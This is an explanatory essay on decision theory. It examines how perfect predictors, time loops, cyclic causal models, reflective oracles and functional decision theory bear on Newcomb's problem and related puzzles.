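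If the receiver sometimes errs, the formula gives a value for every act. Suppose one signal in ten is reversed. Then the box is empty with probability 0.1 under do(one-box). Given an empty box, one-boxing pays $0 and two-boxing pays $1,000. Given a full box, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,001,000. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, whatever she sees, at every error rate above zero. At zero, the formula no longer gives a value for every act, so CDT can't make the comparison. This differs from the case with the opaque box and a calculating Omega, where reaching 100 percent accuracy changed nothing in CDT's comparison.

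We could instead take account of the observation first and then intervene. A standard method for counterfactuals uses two copies of the model that share the same background factors, one for what actually happens and one for what would have happened. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) extends this method to models with loops. In the actual copy, the agent sees an empty box and takes both boxes. In the other, we set her act to one-boxing, the receiver detects this, and the box is full. So if she had one-boxed, she would have won a million.

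Given the backward arrow, this is correct as a counterfactual, but she can't use it as advice. It describes a history in which she was looking at a full box all along. Her box is empty, so the counterfactual doesn't show what she would get by leaving the $1,000 behind now, and no consistent history contains her doing that in front of an empty box.

| Calculation for an agent who sees an empty box | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Difficulty |
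|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene, then condition on the empty box | No value | $1,000 | Nothing to compare |
| Start from the actual history, then intervene | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | The box would be full, contrary to what she sees |
| Intervene and keep the box empty | $0 | $1,000 | The prediction would not match a one-boxer's act |

Most people in front of an empty box would reason as in the last row. But holding the box's contents fixed removes the arrow from the act to the prediction, and that arrow is why CDT recommended one-boxing against a receiver.

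### A filling rule without a loop

The loop disappears if Omega fills the box only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full. The prediction then depends on her policy, not on what she ends up doing, and line 1 of the program becomes

```
1  Y := the act her policy gives for a full box
```

Her policy is in place before the game starts, so a computer can run all four lines in order. Each policy now has exactly one consistent history.

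| Policy | Prediction (her act if the box is full) | Contents of the box | What she does | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | one | $1,000,000 | one-boxes | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | two | $0 | two-boxes | $1,000 |
| One-box only if full | one | $1,000,000 | one-boxes | $1,000,000 |
| One-box only if empty | two | $0 | one-boxes | $0 |

The last agent one-boxes although Omega predicted "two". Omega made no mistake, because it predicted how she would respond to a full box and she never saw one. This rule avoids the contradiction by changing what Omega predicts.

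MacDermott and colleagues adopt this version, as Gary Drescher did before them. They suggest that, in general, an accurate prediction should depend on an agent's decision rule instead of her decision. They also mention that Christopher Meacham keeps the original filling rule but bans policies that falsify the prediction. Banning "one-box only if empty" removes the contradiction, but "one-box only if full" still has two consistent histories.

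Omega cannot use a tachyon receiver to apply the new rule to an agent who would always take both boxes. She never sees a full box, so she never makes the choice that would trigger the signal. Omega must instead work out her response by calculation or by showing a full box to a copy of her.

Followers of CDT do badly under this rule. An agent who sees a full box would get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one, so she would take both. Omega knows this, so she finds the box empty. Followers of EDT would also take both, because their choice is no longer evidence about contents they can already see.

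### Parfit's hitchhiker

The new rule requires Omega to know what an agent would do in a situation she may never face. If Omega is perfect, the situation may even be impossible for her. Chris Leong examines this difficulty in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, using Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit.

A hitchhiker is stranded in the desert. A driver will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him once there. After she reaches town, paying gains her nothing, so it seems she should keep her money. But if she would keep it, the driver leaves her in the desert. In Leong's version, an agent who always pays ends up with −50 units of utility, and one who never pays ends up with −1,000,000. Leong reports a consensus on the forum LessWrong that the hitchhiker should pay.

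He finds the problem surprisingly hard to state if the driver is perfect. Suppose we ask what an agent who never pays would do in town. We are then assuming three things:

1. The driver takes someone to town only if she will pay.
2. This agent never pays.
3. This agent is in town.

1 and 3 imply that she pays, which contradicts 2. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so we can "prove" both that she would pay in town and that she would not. This is a problem for anyone who wants to criticize her choice in town, and a worse one for the driver, who is supposed to predict whether she would pay.

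An obvious repair is to give the driver a tiny error rate. Leong considers a driver who draws a random number from 1 to 10,000. If the number is 1, he picks up the hitchhiker whether or not she would pay. Otherwise, he predicts perfectly. Even if he draws 120, we can easily imagine that he drew 1. In that case an agent who never pays could be in town, so we can ask without contradiction what she would do there.

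Leong objects that an agent may reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from an imperfect one, even one that almost never errs. For example, a hitchhiker might be willing to pay a perfect driver but not a fallible one. If the perfect driver makes his prediction by imagining that he might err, he concludes that she won't pay and leaves her behind, even though she would have paid him. The repair gives the wrong prediction because it substitutes what she would do with a fallible driver for what she would do with a perfect one. This is a problem even if it is irrational to treat the drivers differently, because a perfect driver has to be right about irrational people too.

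Leong also considers a driver who predicts whether it is logically coherent for the agent to be in town, but does not see what this would mean concretely. A promise not to pay in an impossible situation seems empty, and since everything is true in a contradictory situation, all such situations look the same.

He himself proposes asking how the agent responds to inputs instead of how she acts in situations. We treat her as a procedure that receives a sequence of observations and returns an act. The observations include the statement of the problem, as if an oracle had told her the rules. The sequence "these are the rules, I was in the desert, now I am in town" describes something that can happen to an agent who always pays. We give the same sequence to an agent who never pays and record what she returns. She returns "don't pay", so the driver leaves her in the desert.

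No contradiction arises, because she can receive a report that she is in town without being in town. Leong says we can meaningfully ask what she would do given an impossible input, though not what she would do in an impossible situation. Her model of the world rules out the report, but the model could be wrong, so she can still have a response ready. Her commitment not to pay then describes how she responds to that input. Leong adds that she might respond differently to different sequences that could lead to the same situation, so we need to say which one the driver uses. He later noticed that updateless decision theory already used something very similar.

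The second filling rule requires a response to the input "the box is full", and the proposal supplies one even for an agent who always takes both boxes and never sees a full box. The proposal does not solve the problem with the first filling rule. An agent who one-boxes only if the box is empty has a clear response to both inputs but no consistent history.

### Predictions that an agent can thwart

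The transparent box belongs to an older line of argument about predictions that people learn in advance. In 1956, the philosopher Max Black argued that an effect cannot come before its cause, because once the supposed effect has happened, we could prevent the cause. Suppose someone claims that one-boxing on Wednesday causes the box to be full on Tuesday. We could look into the box on Tuesday and, whenever it was full, take both boxes on Wednesday. Either we succeed, in which case one-boxing does not cause the full box, or something always stops us.

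Michael Dummett replied in 1964 that this works only if we can find out whether the earlier event has happened independently of what we intend to do. If we cannot, we can coherently believe that our act brings about the earlier event. The argument therefore counts against a receiver that matches the agent's actual choice and displays the result, but not against one whose output stays in an opaque box, as in the standard problem.

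An agent can also make a prediction false without any influence from the future. Suppose Omega calculates its prediction on Monday and must show the agent the box on Wednesday. If she one-boxes only when the box is empty, any prediction Omega makes will be false. This time a consistent history exists, and Omega is wrong in it. MacDermott and colleagues make a related point about statistics. A predictor might be described as filling the box in 99 percent of the cases where the agent one-boxes and leaving it empty in 99 percent of the cases where she two-boxes. An agent with this policy makes that description false, regardless of what causes what.

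In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) studies the simplest machine of this kind. It has a green light and a red light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. Anyone could build one, and it is deterministic. Yet if determinism is true, an intelligence that knew the complete state of the world and the laws of nature should be able to calculate which light will flash. Karl Popper and Michael Scriven raised versions of this puzzle in the mid-twentieth century, and Lewis was among those who answered Scriven.

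Part of the explanation is that the prediction helps cause the flash. To work out what the machine will do, the predictor needs to know the machine's input, which is the prediction it has not yet made. As soon as the predictor settles on an answer, it has to change it. Someone else who keeps her own prediction secret avoids this problem, because she can treat the announced prediction as another fact about the world.

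Ismael gives a version with no machine. We ask an oracle, "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?" Neither "yes" nor "no" is correct. If we replace 'no' with 'yes' in the question, both answers are correct. These cases correspond to the last two policies in our first table, with "no true answer" in place of "no consistent history" and "two true answers" in place of "two consistent histories".

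Ismael also draws the stronger conclusion that nothing inside a deterministic universe could predict everything from its knowledge of the past. However many past events a predictor knows about, the laws allow a further event that would change what happens next. To derive the future, the predictor would have to know that it had left nothing out, and no collection of local observations can show that. Relativity makes the limit more definite, because any event some time ahead can depend on influences that have not had time to reach the predictor.

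This matters for the calculating Omega, which we supposed could measure everything that might affect the agent's choice. Suppose Omega scans her twelve hours before she chooses. A burst of radiation that leaves a source six light-hours away at the time of the scan could reach her before she chooses, but Omega could not have detected it when making the prediction. If Ismael is right, an Omega inside our universe that predicts by calculation could not be infallible. But such radiation would rarely change how many boxes someone takes, so Omega could still be right in every game it plays.

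The third limit concerns computation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. In one version of his proof, if such a program existed, we could write a second program that ran the first on the second's own code and then did the opposite of what the first predicted, making the prediction false.

The same construction works against Omega if the agent is also a program. Suppose she runs a copy of Omega's prediction program on her own code, then one-boxes if it returns "two" and two-boxes if it returns "one". Any answer the program returns is wrong. If Omega predicts by running her code, the program never returns an answer, because her code runs Omega's, which runs hers, and so on without end. This works even if the boxes are opaque, because she calculates the prediction instead of seeing it.

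The proof rules out a program that correctly predicts every possible agent, including those able to run it. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* describes a similar limit on speed: every universal predictor is too slow for some tasks, in particular for predicting its own actions. Omega can avoid the problem by playing only against agents who lack its program or the time to run it. A person with a minute to choose one box or both cannot simulate a superintelligence that spent all night simulating her. So the halting problem gives us no reason to think Newcomb's problem is incoherent, though it does mean the story has to limit what the agent can compute.

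### Causal models with cycles

A structural causal model is called cyclic if its arrows form a loop. Cyclic models can describe time travel, but researchers also use them for ordinary feedback, such as a thermostat that responds to the temperature it controls. *Foundations of structural causal models with cycles and latent variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) gives a general theory of these models and shows that they lack many convenient properties of models without cycles.

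The earlier paper by Bongers and colleagues sets out the basic definitions. Let x stand for the values of all the variables in the model and e for the background factors. The lines of the program together form the equation

x = f(x, e)

A solution is an assignment of values that satisfies this equation, so we treat it as a consistent history. The model is solvable if the equation has at least one solution for almost every value of e, meaning that any exceptions have a total probability of zero. It is uniquely solvable if the equation has exactly one solution for almost every e. A model without cycles is always uniquely solvable, because we can compute its variables in causal order.

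A model with a cycle can have one consistent outcome, none, or several, depending on its equations. Suppose it has two variables, x₁ and x₂, with x₂ := x₁, and let e be a nonzero number.

| First equation | What it implies | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ := e² | x₁ = e² (no cycle) | One |
| x₁ := x₂ − x₂² + e² | x₁² = e² | Two, x₁ = e and x₁ = −e |
| x₁ := x₂ + e² | 0 = e² | None |

The second and third models have the same arrows, so a diagram alone does not determine whether a cyclic model has solutions. Likewise, in the transparent box case, the policies "one-box only if full" and "one-box only if empty" give the same loop of arrows, and only the functions differ.

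Interventions cause further trouble. In a model without cycles, an intervention only removes arrows, so it cannot create a cycle, and the edited model always has exactly one solution. This is why every edited program in the earlier sections gave an answer. In a cyclic model, an intervention can destroy the solution. Bongers and colleagues give an example with three variables, which we can simplify by setting the background factors to zero:

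x₁ := x₂

x₂ := x₁ + x₃

x₃ := −x₁

If we substitute the third equation into the second, we get x₂ = 0, so all three variables are 0. If we then intervene to set x₃ to 1, the first equation still requires x₁ and x₂ to be equal, but the second requires x₂ to be larger than x₁ by 1, so there is no solution. If we also set x₂ to 1, x₁ becomes 1 and there is a solution again. The first intervention removed one loop but left another between x₁ and x₂, whose consistency had depended on x₃.

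We can do the same to the transparent box. Suppose a dial in the agent's head selects her policy and is set to "always one-box". There is one consistent history, in which she wins a million. If we intervene and turn the dial to "one-box only if empty", no consistent history remains, even though this is an ordinary intervention on a variable outside the loop. An intervention on her act always gives an answer because it cuts the model's only loop.

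In ordinary feedback, equations often describe the state a system settles into, so if they have no solution, the system may just never settle. A thermostat with a wiring fault, for example, can switch the heating on and off forever. But in a time loop, as Baumeler and Tselentis stress, nothing goes round repeatedly. The values only have to be consistent with each other, and if no values are, there is no history in which the agent plays the game.

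When there are several solutions, the model does not determine a unique probability distribution, and CDT and EDT both need probabilities. Take the agent who one-boxes only if the box is full, and let r be the probability that she finds it full. Her expected winnings are

1,000,000r + 1,000(1 − r) = 1,000 + 999,000r

Any value of r from 0 to 1 satisfies every line of the program, so her policy could be worth anything from $1,000 to $1,000,000. To choose between this policy and another, she needs a further rule that assigns probabilities to the consistent histories.

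## How can a world that contains a loop be computed at all?

When a world contains a loop, a computer can't work out the variables one after another. It can instead list every possible history and discard those that violate any line of the program.

In the transparent-box game, the prediction Y, the contents B and the act A each have two possible values, so there are eight candidate histories. Line 1 requires the prediction to match the act, which removes four. Line 2 requires the box to match the prediction, which removes two more. That leaves a full box with one-boxing and an empty box with two-boxing, and line 3 keeps both, one or neither, depending on the agent's policy. Each candidate already specifies all three values, so checking it never requires a value that hasn't been computed yet.

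Yudkowsky says in a comment on his LessWrong post *causal universes* that an ordinary computer could simulate a discrete universe with self-consistent time travel in finite time. A small example is the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbors. Suppose the grid has 16 cells and lasts for three ticks, and one cell on the second tick copies its own state on the third. A complete history takes 48 bits, so there are 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion, candidates. A cluster of computers could check them all and keep those that obey the rules, but each extra bit doubles the work. Two of the remaining histories can start from the same grid and differ in whether the looping cell is alive.

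An easier way to program time travel is to save the state of the world at 8 p.m. and, when someone leaves for the past at 9 p.m., reload that state, add the traveler and carry on. This runs forward without difficulty, but it produces two versions of 8 p.m., one with the traveler and one without, so it simulates a past that people can overwrite rather than a loop.

### Time travel in a single history

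Lewis (1976), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, argued that time travel is possible with only one version of the past. His character Tim hates his grandfather and travels back to 1920 to kill him. Tim buys a rifle, practices for hours, and one day in 1921 lies in wait as Grandfather walks toward him. Grandfather died in bed in 1957, so we know that Tim fails, but no special force has to stop him. Perhaps a noise distracts him, he misses, or he loses his nerve.

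Lewis says that Tim can kill Grandfather relative to the facts about his rifle, his aim and the distance, but not relative to a larger set of facts that includes Grandfather's later life. We get a contradiction only if we switch between the two sets mid-argument.

To rank her acts, an agent has to know which of these senses determines her options. Wasserman (2026), in a fiftieth-anniversary review also called *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, agrees with Kadri Vihvelin that we ordinarily have an option only if we would, or at least might, succeed if we tried. Tim would fail whatever he tried. Wasserman suggests that an agent is able to do only what is compatible with her own causal history. If so, an agent who sees an empty box prepared by a perfect receiver is unable to one-box, although nothing restrains her, because the empty box is among the causes of her choice and no consistent history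 contains both the empty box and one-boxing. CDT would then have only one act to evaluate. On Lewis's narrower set of facts, she has two options, and CDT has to assign a value to one that cannot occur.

Lewis's method for such cases is to suppose the act happens and keep everything else as close to actual history as consistency allows. If Tim had killed Grandfather, Tim might have been someone else's grandson, or Grandfather might have come back from the dead. Lewis admitted that it is hard to say which revision is smallest. The empty box has the same problem, since one-boxing is worth nothing if we suppose the receiver failed, and $1,000,000 if we suppose the box was full all along.

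The physicist Igor Novikov made consistency a principle of physics. *Cauchy problem in spacetimes with closed timelike curves*, which he wrote with Kip Thorne and others in 1990, concerns paths through spacetime that lead back to their own starting point. Its principle of self-consistency states that a local solution to the equations of physics can occur only if it extends to a solution for the whole of spacetime. In terms of the search, only histories that pass the check can occur.

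Joseph Polchinski tested the idea with a billiard ball that enters a wormhole, comes out earlier, and knocks its younger self off course so that it never enters. Two Caltech students, Fernando Echeverria and Gunnar Klinkhammer, found a consistent alternative. The older ball comes out at a slightly different angle and strikes only a glancing blow, which sends the younger ball into the wormhole on exactly the path that produces that blow. This compromise works because a ball can be deflected slightly, but an agent who one-boxes only if the box is empty has no intermediate act available.

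### A bit that comes back as its opposite

In *Quantum mechanics near closed timelike lines*, Deutsch (1991) argued that time loops impose "paradoxical" constraints on matter in classical physics, but not in quantum mechanics. In *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, Aaronson and Watrous (2008) point out that his way of avoiding these constraints works just as well in a classical theory with probabilities.

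Suppose that a bit, 0 or 1, travels around a loop and a machine reverses it on the way. The equation is x = 1 − x, which neither value satisfies. Deutsch's condition applies to the probabilities instead of the value. Let r be the probability that the bit is 1 when it enters the machine. It leaves as 1 whenever it entered as 0, so it leaves as 1 with probability 1 − r. The distribution is consistent if

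r = 1 − r

and the only solution is r = 0.5. In the grandfather paradox, you are born with probability one half, and if you are born, you go back and kill your grandfather, so you are born with probability one half.

A consistent distribution always exists if the loop can carry only finitely many values. We can calculate one by starting with any value and applying the machine repeatedly, though these repetitions happen only in our calculation. Eventually a value must repeat, and from then on the values form a cycle. If we give every value in the cycle the same probability, the distribution stays the same when the machine moves each value to the next. For the reversed bit, the values alternate between 0 and 1, so each has probability one half.

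In Deutsch's quantum version, the circuit also acts on ordinary quantum bits that never enter the loop. As Aaronson and Watrous write it, with the notation slightly shortened, the condition is

Tr_CR[ Q (ρ ⊗ |0⟩⟨0|) Q† ] = ρ

Here ρ is the density matrix of the system in the loop, a table of numbers that determines the probability of every measurement result. The ordinary quantum bits all start at 0, in the state |0⟩⟨0|, and ⊗ joins the two systems. Multiplying by Q on the left and its conjugate transpose Q† on the right applies the circuit to both. Tr_CR then discards the ordinary bits, and what remains must equal the original ρ. *Quantum Interactions with Closed Timelike Curves and Superluminal Signaling* (2013) describes this condition as a system leaving the past mouth of a wormhole in the same state in which it entered the future mouth. If Q only flips the bit in the loop, it swaps the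 probabilities of 0 and 1, so they must be equal. Deutsch proved that every such circuit has at least one consistent ρ.

We can now calculate odds for the agent who one-boxes only if the transparent box is empty, for whom the search found no history. If the box is full with probability r, she one-boxes with probability 1 − r, so r = 1 − r and r is again 0.5. Half the time she finds the million and takes both boxes, for $1,001,000. The other half she takes only the empty box and gets nothing. On average she wins $500,500.

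But the prediction is wrong every time. She takes both boxes when the receiver reports "one", and one box when it reports "two". The reports match her acts only in their overall frequencies. This is easier to picture with a kind of time travel that Lewis mentions, in which Tim leaves a branch of history where Grandfather lives and arrives in another where Tim kills him. The report "one" could come from a branch where she one-boxed and arrive in a branch where she takes both boxes, so Omega would be receiving accurate news about a different branch.

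### What a loop could compute

Suppose someone has forgotten the three-digit combination of a safe. She builds a machine that takes a number from 000 to 999, returns it unchanged if it opens the safe, and otherwise adds 1, going from 999 back to 000. She sends the machine's output back in time to be its input. The correct combination is the only consistent input, so it comes out without anyone trying the other 999. Aaronson and Watrous describe the same device for problems with 2ⁿ possible solutions.

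They prove that a computer with a loop of this kind could efficiently solve exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems an ordinary computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem (as n² or n³, say, but not 2ⁿ), though it may need an enormous amount of time. One such problem is whether White can force a win within n² moves from a given position on an n × n Go board. With a loop, a quantum computer could efficiently solve no more problems than a classical one.

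To show that a loop computer can solve all these problems, they put a long computation inside the loop. The loop carries one stage of the computation together with an answer bit. If the stage is unfinished, the machine advances it by one step and leaves the bit unchanged. If it is the final stage, the machine returns to the first stage and sets the bit to the result. The only cycle then runs through the whole computation with the correct answer attached to every stage. Whichever stage comes out of the loop therefore carries the right answer, though the machine has performed only one step.

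For the converse, an ordinary computer can start with any value and apply the machine 2ᵖ times, where p is the number of bits in the loop, by which point it must have reached a cycle. This needs little memory because the computer stores only the current value, but a loop of 100 bits would take about 10³⁰ steps.

This is why consistent histories are hard to compute in general. A fast method that worked for every loop would also solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, and most computer scientists think that no ordinary computer can do that. Checking eight candidate histories takes very little computation. But if the loop ran through the agent's whole process of deliberation, solving it could take more computation than is feasible, and she would have to solve it before she could assign a value to any act.

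*Turing Machines Equipped with CTC in Physical Universes* (Babaee and Didehvar, 2023) explains a later result by Aaronson and others that such a computer could solve the halting problem if there is no limit on how much information the loop carries. The loop carries a record of a program's first few steps. If the record shows the program stopping, the machine leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the machine adds one more step or restarts the record, with equal probability. If the program ever stops, the complete record is the only stable one.

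Babaee and Didehvar doubt that this machine could exist, because any particle that survived a full trip around the loop would be present infinitely many times. Their objection seems to assume that the trip happens repeatedly rather than once in a single history.

An Omega with this computer could predict every ordinary program, but not an agent who consulted the same computer and did the opposite.

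### Announcing a probability

Suppose an oracle announces the probability r that an agent will one-box, and she responds by one-boxing with probability 1 − r. If it announces 0.8, she one-boxes with probability 0.2 and the announcement is false. The only accurate announcement is 0.5, just as for the reversed bit.

More generally, let f(r) be the probability that she one-boxes after hearing r. An announcement is accurate if f(r) = r, and there must be at least one such r if f is continuous, meaning that her response never jumps. The difference f(r) − r is at least 0 at r = 0 and at most 0 at r = 1, so if f is continuous, the difference must equal 0 for some r from 0 to 1.

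If her response to the announcement isn't continuous, there may be no accurate announcement. Suppose she always one-boxes if r is below 0.5 and always two-boxes otherwise. Then only 0 or 1 could be accurate, but she one-boxes after hearing 0 and two-boxes after hearing 1. We can solve this by letting her choose at random, with any probability, at the point where her response jumps. The announcement 0.5 is then accurate if she one-boxes half the time on hearing it.

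An agent who maximizes expected utility switches abruptly from one act to another as soon as the other becomes better. In Death in Damascus, an agent who follows CDT prefers to stay in Damascus if the probability d that Death will be there is below 0.5005, and to flee if it is above. Suppose that Death announces d, goes to Damascus with that probability, and wants d to equal the probability that the agent stays. Any announcement other than 0.5005 would be wrong, because she would then be certain to stay or certain to flee. At 0.5005 she is indifferent, and the announcement is accurate if she stays with exactly that probability.

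Death now finds her only about half the time, so CDT's value of $499,500 for each act, which was wrong against a perfect Death, is now what she gets on average. An agent who uses such announcements to rank her acts gets accurate values, but for a problem with a fallible predictor rather than a perfect one.

### Programs that consult the same oracle

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, extend this idea to programs that consult an oracle about one another. Their oracle O takes a program M and a probability p, and in effect reports whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. For programs that are sure to stop and return 0 or 1, the rules are:

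- If M returns 1 with a probability above p, then O(M, p) = 1.
- If M returns 1 with a probability below p, then O(M, p) = 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either, at random.

M can itself call the oracle. For example, it can call O(M, 0.5) and return the opposite of the result. If O returned 1 more than half the time, M would return 1 less than half the time, and the rules would then require O to return 0, which is a contradiction. Assuming that O returns 1 less than half the time leads to a similar contradiction. So O and M must each return 1 exactly half the time.

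Fallenstein and colleagues use a generalization of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle obeys the rules for all programs at once. The theorem replaces the continuity of f with two conditions. For each state of the system, the permitted responses must form a nonempty, closed and convex set, and the limit of a sequence of permitted responses must also be permitted. The oracle can meet these conditions because it is free to randomize at exactly p.

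They use the oracle to build a causal decision theorist. Applied to Newcomb's problem with opaque boxes, this agent avoids the endless regress of two programs that run each other. Let her program A return 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing, and let Omega fill the box only if O(A, 0.5) = 1. To compare her acts, she consults the oracle about an auxiliary program E, which returns 1 with probability

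(u(one-box) − u(two-box) + 1) / 2

where the utilities lie between 0 and 1. If we divide the dollar amounts by 1,001,000, two-boxing is ahead by 1,000/1,001,000 on average, whatever is in the box, because imagining a different act leaves Omega's query to the oracle as it was. E therefore returns 1 with a probability of about 0.4995. This is below one half, so O(E, 0.5) = 0 and she takes both boxes. Since A never returns 1, O(A, 0.5) is also 0, and the box is empty. The oracle lets CDT finish its calculation without changing its advice.

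A computer can't necessarily imitate such an oracle, even though the oracle exists. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to construct its answers for a finite set of questions, provided that the programs consult it only about questions in the set and only a bounded number of times. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to obtain limit-computable strategies. A computer can approximate these with a series of guesses that eventually settle, but it may never be able to detect that they have.

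### When several histories are consistent

A reflective oracle always has a consistent set of answers, but it may have more than one. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who use one play a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game between such agents, there is a reflective oracle that produces it. Suppose two drivers approach each other and each must choose left or right. It is an equilibrium for both to choose left, for both to choose right, or for each to toss a coin. A reflective oracle could produce any of these, so the drivers' programs and payoffs do not determine what happens.

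Deutsch's condition can also allow more than one distribution. For the agent who one-boxes only if the transparent box is full, it reduces to r = r, so it still doesn't determine the probability r that she finds the million. Aaronson and Watrous show how sensitive such a loop can be by describing two machines that differ from each other, and from a machine that changes nothing, by an arbitrarily small amount ε. Each has only one consistent distribution, but the two distributions are completely different. In the transparent-box game, each machine corresponds to a receiver that sometimes misreports one act but never the other.

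| Receiver's errors | Probability that the box is full | Her average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anything from 0 to 1 | $1,000 to $1,000,000 |
| Reports "two" as "one" with probability ε | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Reports "one" as "two" with probability ε | 0 | $1,000 |
| Reverses either report with probability ε | 0.5 | $500,500 |

For example, in the second row the box is full if she one-boxed, and also in a fraction ε of the cases where she did not. The condition is r = r + ε(1 − r), which holds only if r = 1, whether ε is one in a hundred or one in a trillion. So we cannot find the value of her policy against a perfect receiver by imagining a nearly perfect one, unless we know which errors the nearly perfect one makes.

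Physics might supply a rule for choosing among the consistent histories. Polchinski's billiard ball has many consistent paths, in some cases infinitely many. Thorne and Klinkhammer applied quantum mechanics, summing over only the consistent paths, and obtained a definite probability for each.

There might also be no explanation of why one history occurs and not another. In Lewis's example, which resembles the book whose proof nobody worked out, a time traveler learns from his older self how to build a time machine. Each part of the loop has a cause, but the loop as a whole has none. Lewis found this strange but not impossible, and compared it to other things without a cause, such as the Big Bang or the decay of a tritium atom. The comparison is less useful to an agent than to a metaphysician, because an agent needs probabilities to calculate expected value. Physics gives the probability that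 a tritium atom will decay within a year, but an unexplained loop need not have a probability.

She can still compare some policies. Against a perfect receiver, always one-boxing is at least as good as one-boxing only if the box is full, which is at least as good as always two-boxing. This holds whatever the probability r that the box is full under the second policy. But suppose Deutsch's condition gives $500,500 to an agent who one-boxes only if the box is empty. When r is above 0.5, that policy is worse than one-boxing only if the box is full, and when r is below 0.5, it is better.

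## How have decision procedures been changed to handle a perfect predictor?

When a perfect predictor receives no information from the future, causal decision theory (CDT) gives weight to outcomes where the prediction is wrong, because it varies the agent's act while holding the prediction fixed. Proposed repairs intervene on something earlier than the act, change the causal arrows in the model, make the agent uncertain who she is, or rule out, before the agent chooses, the outcomes where the act and the prediction don't match.

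### Overwriting the computation

Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory in 2010, and he and Soares later developed its central idea into functional decision theory (FDT). The idea is that a decision is the output of a computation that can run in more than one place. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither display causes the other, but both depend on the same fact of arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence. The agent's brain computes her decision function, and a predictor with an accurate model of her in effect computes it too.

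We can give the function's output its own line in the program, as F. For an Omega that never errs, the program is

```
1  F := the output of her decision function ("one" or "two")
2  Y := F
3  B := $1,000,000 if Y = "one", $0 if Y = "two"
4  A := F
5  W := B if A = "one", B + $1,000 if A = "two"
```

CDT overwrites line 4. FDT overwrites line 1 and lets the computer run the rest.

| Line | do(F = "one") | do(F = "two") |
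|---|---|---|
| 1: output F (replaced) | one | two |
| 2: prediction Y | one | two |
| 3: opaque box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| 4: act A | one | two |
| 5: winnings W | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Under FDT, the prediction and the act change together, so FDT considers no case in which Omega is mistaken, and it recommends one-boxing. CDT ranks acts by E[W | do(A = a)], while FDT ranks them by E[W | do(F = a)]. If Omega is right only 99 percent of the time, the expected payoff under FDT is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

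EDT gives the same figures, but it differs from FDT in Skyrms's smoking lesion problem. A lesion makes people love smoking and also causes a fatal cancer in 99 percent of those who have it, compared with 1 percent of those who don't. Smoking itself is harmless. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000. Under standard EDT, she should not smoke, because smoking is evidence that she has the lesion. Under FDT, she should smoke. The lesion does not compute her decision function, so supposing a different output does not change her chance of cancer, and smoking is better by $1,000.

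Yudkowsky argued that even a follower of CDT should see a difference between the two problems. She would accept a binding commitment to take one box if it came into force before Omega predicts, because it would cause Omega to fill the box. She would refuse a binding commitment not to smoke, even one that came into force before the cancer spreads, because it would do nothing for her health.

FDT recommends one-boxing even to an agent who is already sure that she will one-box, and therefore sure that the box is full. Her certainty might seem to undermine that recommendation, since it suggests she could take the extra $1,000 as well. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that to consider taking both boxes, she has to suppose that her function returns "two", and under that supposition the box is empty. She is confident of the million only because she expects her function to return "one".

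Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single act. In the transparent-box game, Omega fills the box only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full. Followers of CDT and EDT would take both boxes. An updateless agent picks the policy that is best as judged from before the game, without conditioning on what she sees, so she leaves the visible $1,000 behind. A follower of FDT does the same. MacDermott and colleagues attribute FDT's choice in this game to updatelessness, not to its unusual view of what depends on what, since an updateless version of CDT would also one-box.

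### If a computation had a different output

FDT also asks the agent to suppose something logically impossible, because her decision function has only one output for a given input. CDT at worst asks her to suppose that a law of nature is broken. Philosophers call conditionals that start from an impossibility counterpossibles, and they have no agreed account of which ones are true.

This difficulty doesn't show up in the program because we wrote lines 2 and 4 by hand. In a richer model, someone has to decide which other facts would change along with F. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, would 6289 + 1048 be 7338? If the agent's function returned "two", would the guess of a friend who knows her fairly well also change? Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the lack of an answer to such questions is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Their formula takes a diagram of logical dependencies as given. Pearl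 showed how to infer causal diagrams from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical ones.

The agent can't avoid the problem by asking what would happen if she used a different decision function. Omega predicts the function she really has, so for the prediction to match her act, she would have to imagine Omega treating her real function as though it behaved like the other one, which is the original impossibility again.

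Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though its falsity may well be a contradiction. An agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how this predictor's forecast would differ if her function returned something else. The comparison with mathematicians works best for an agent who hasn't yet worked out what she will do, because she too is exploring a claim she can't yet refute. It works less well once she knows that the function returns "one" and asks what would have happened otherwise. A contradiction implies everything, so she needs a rule for which consequences to ignore.

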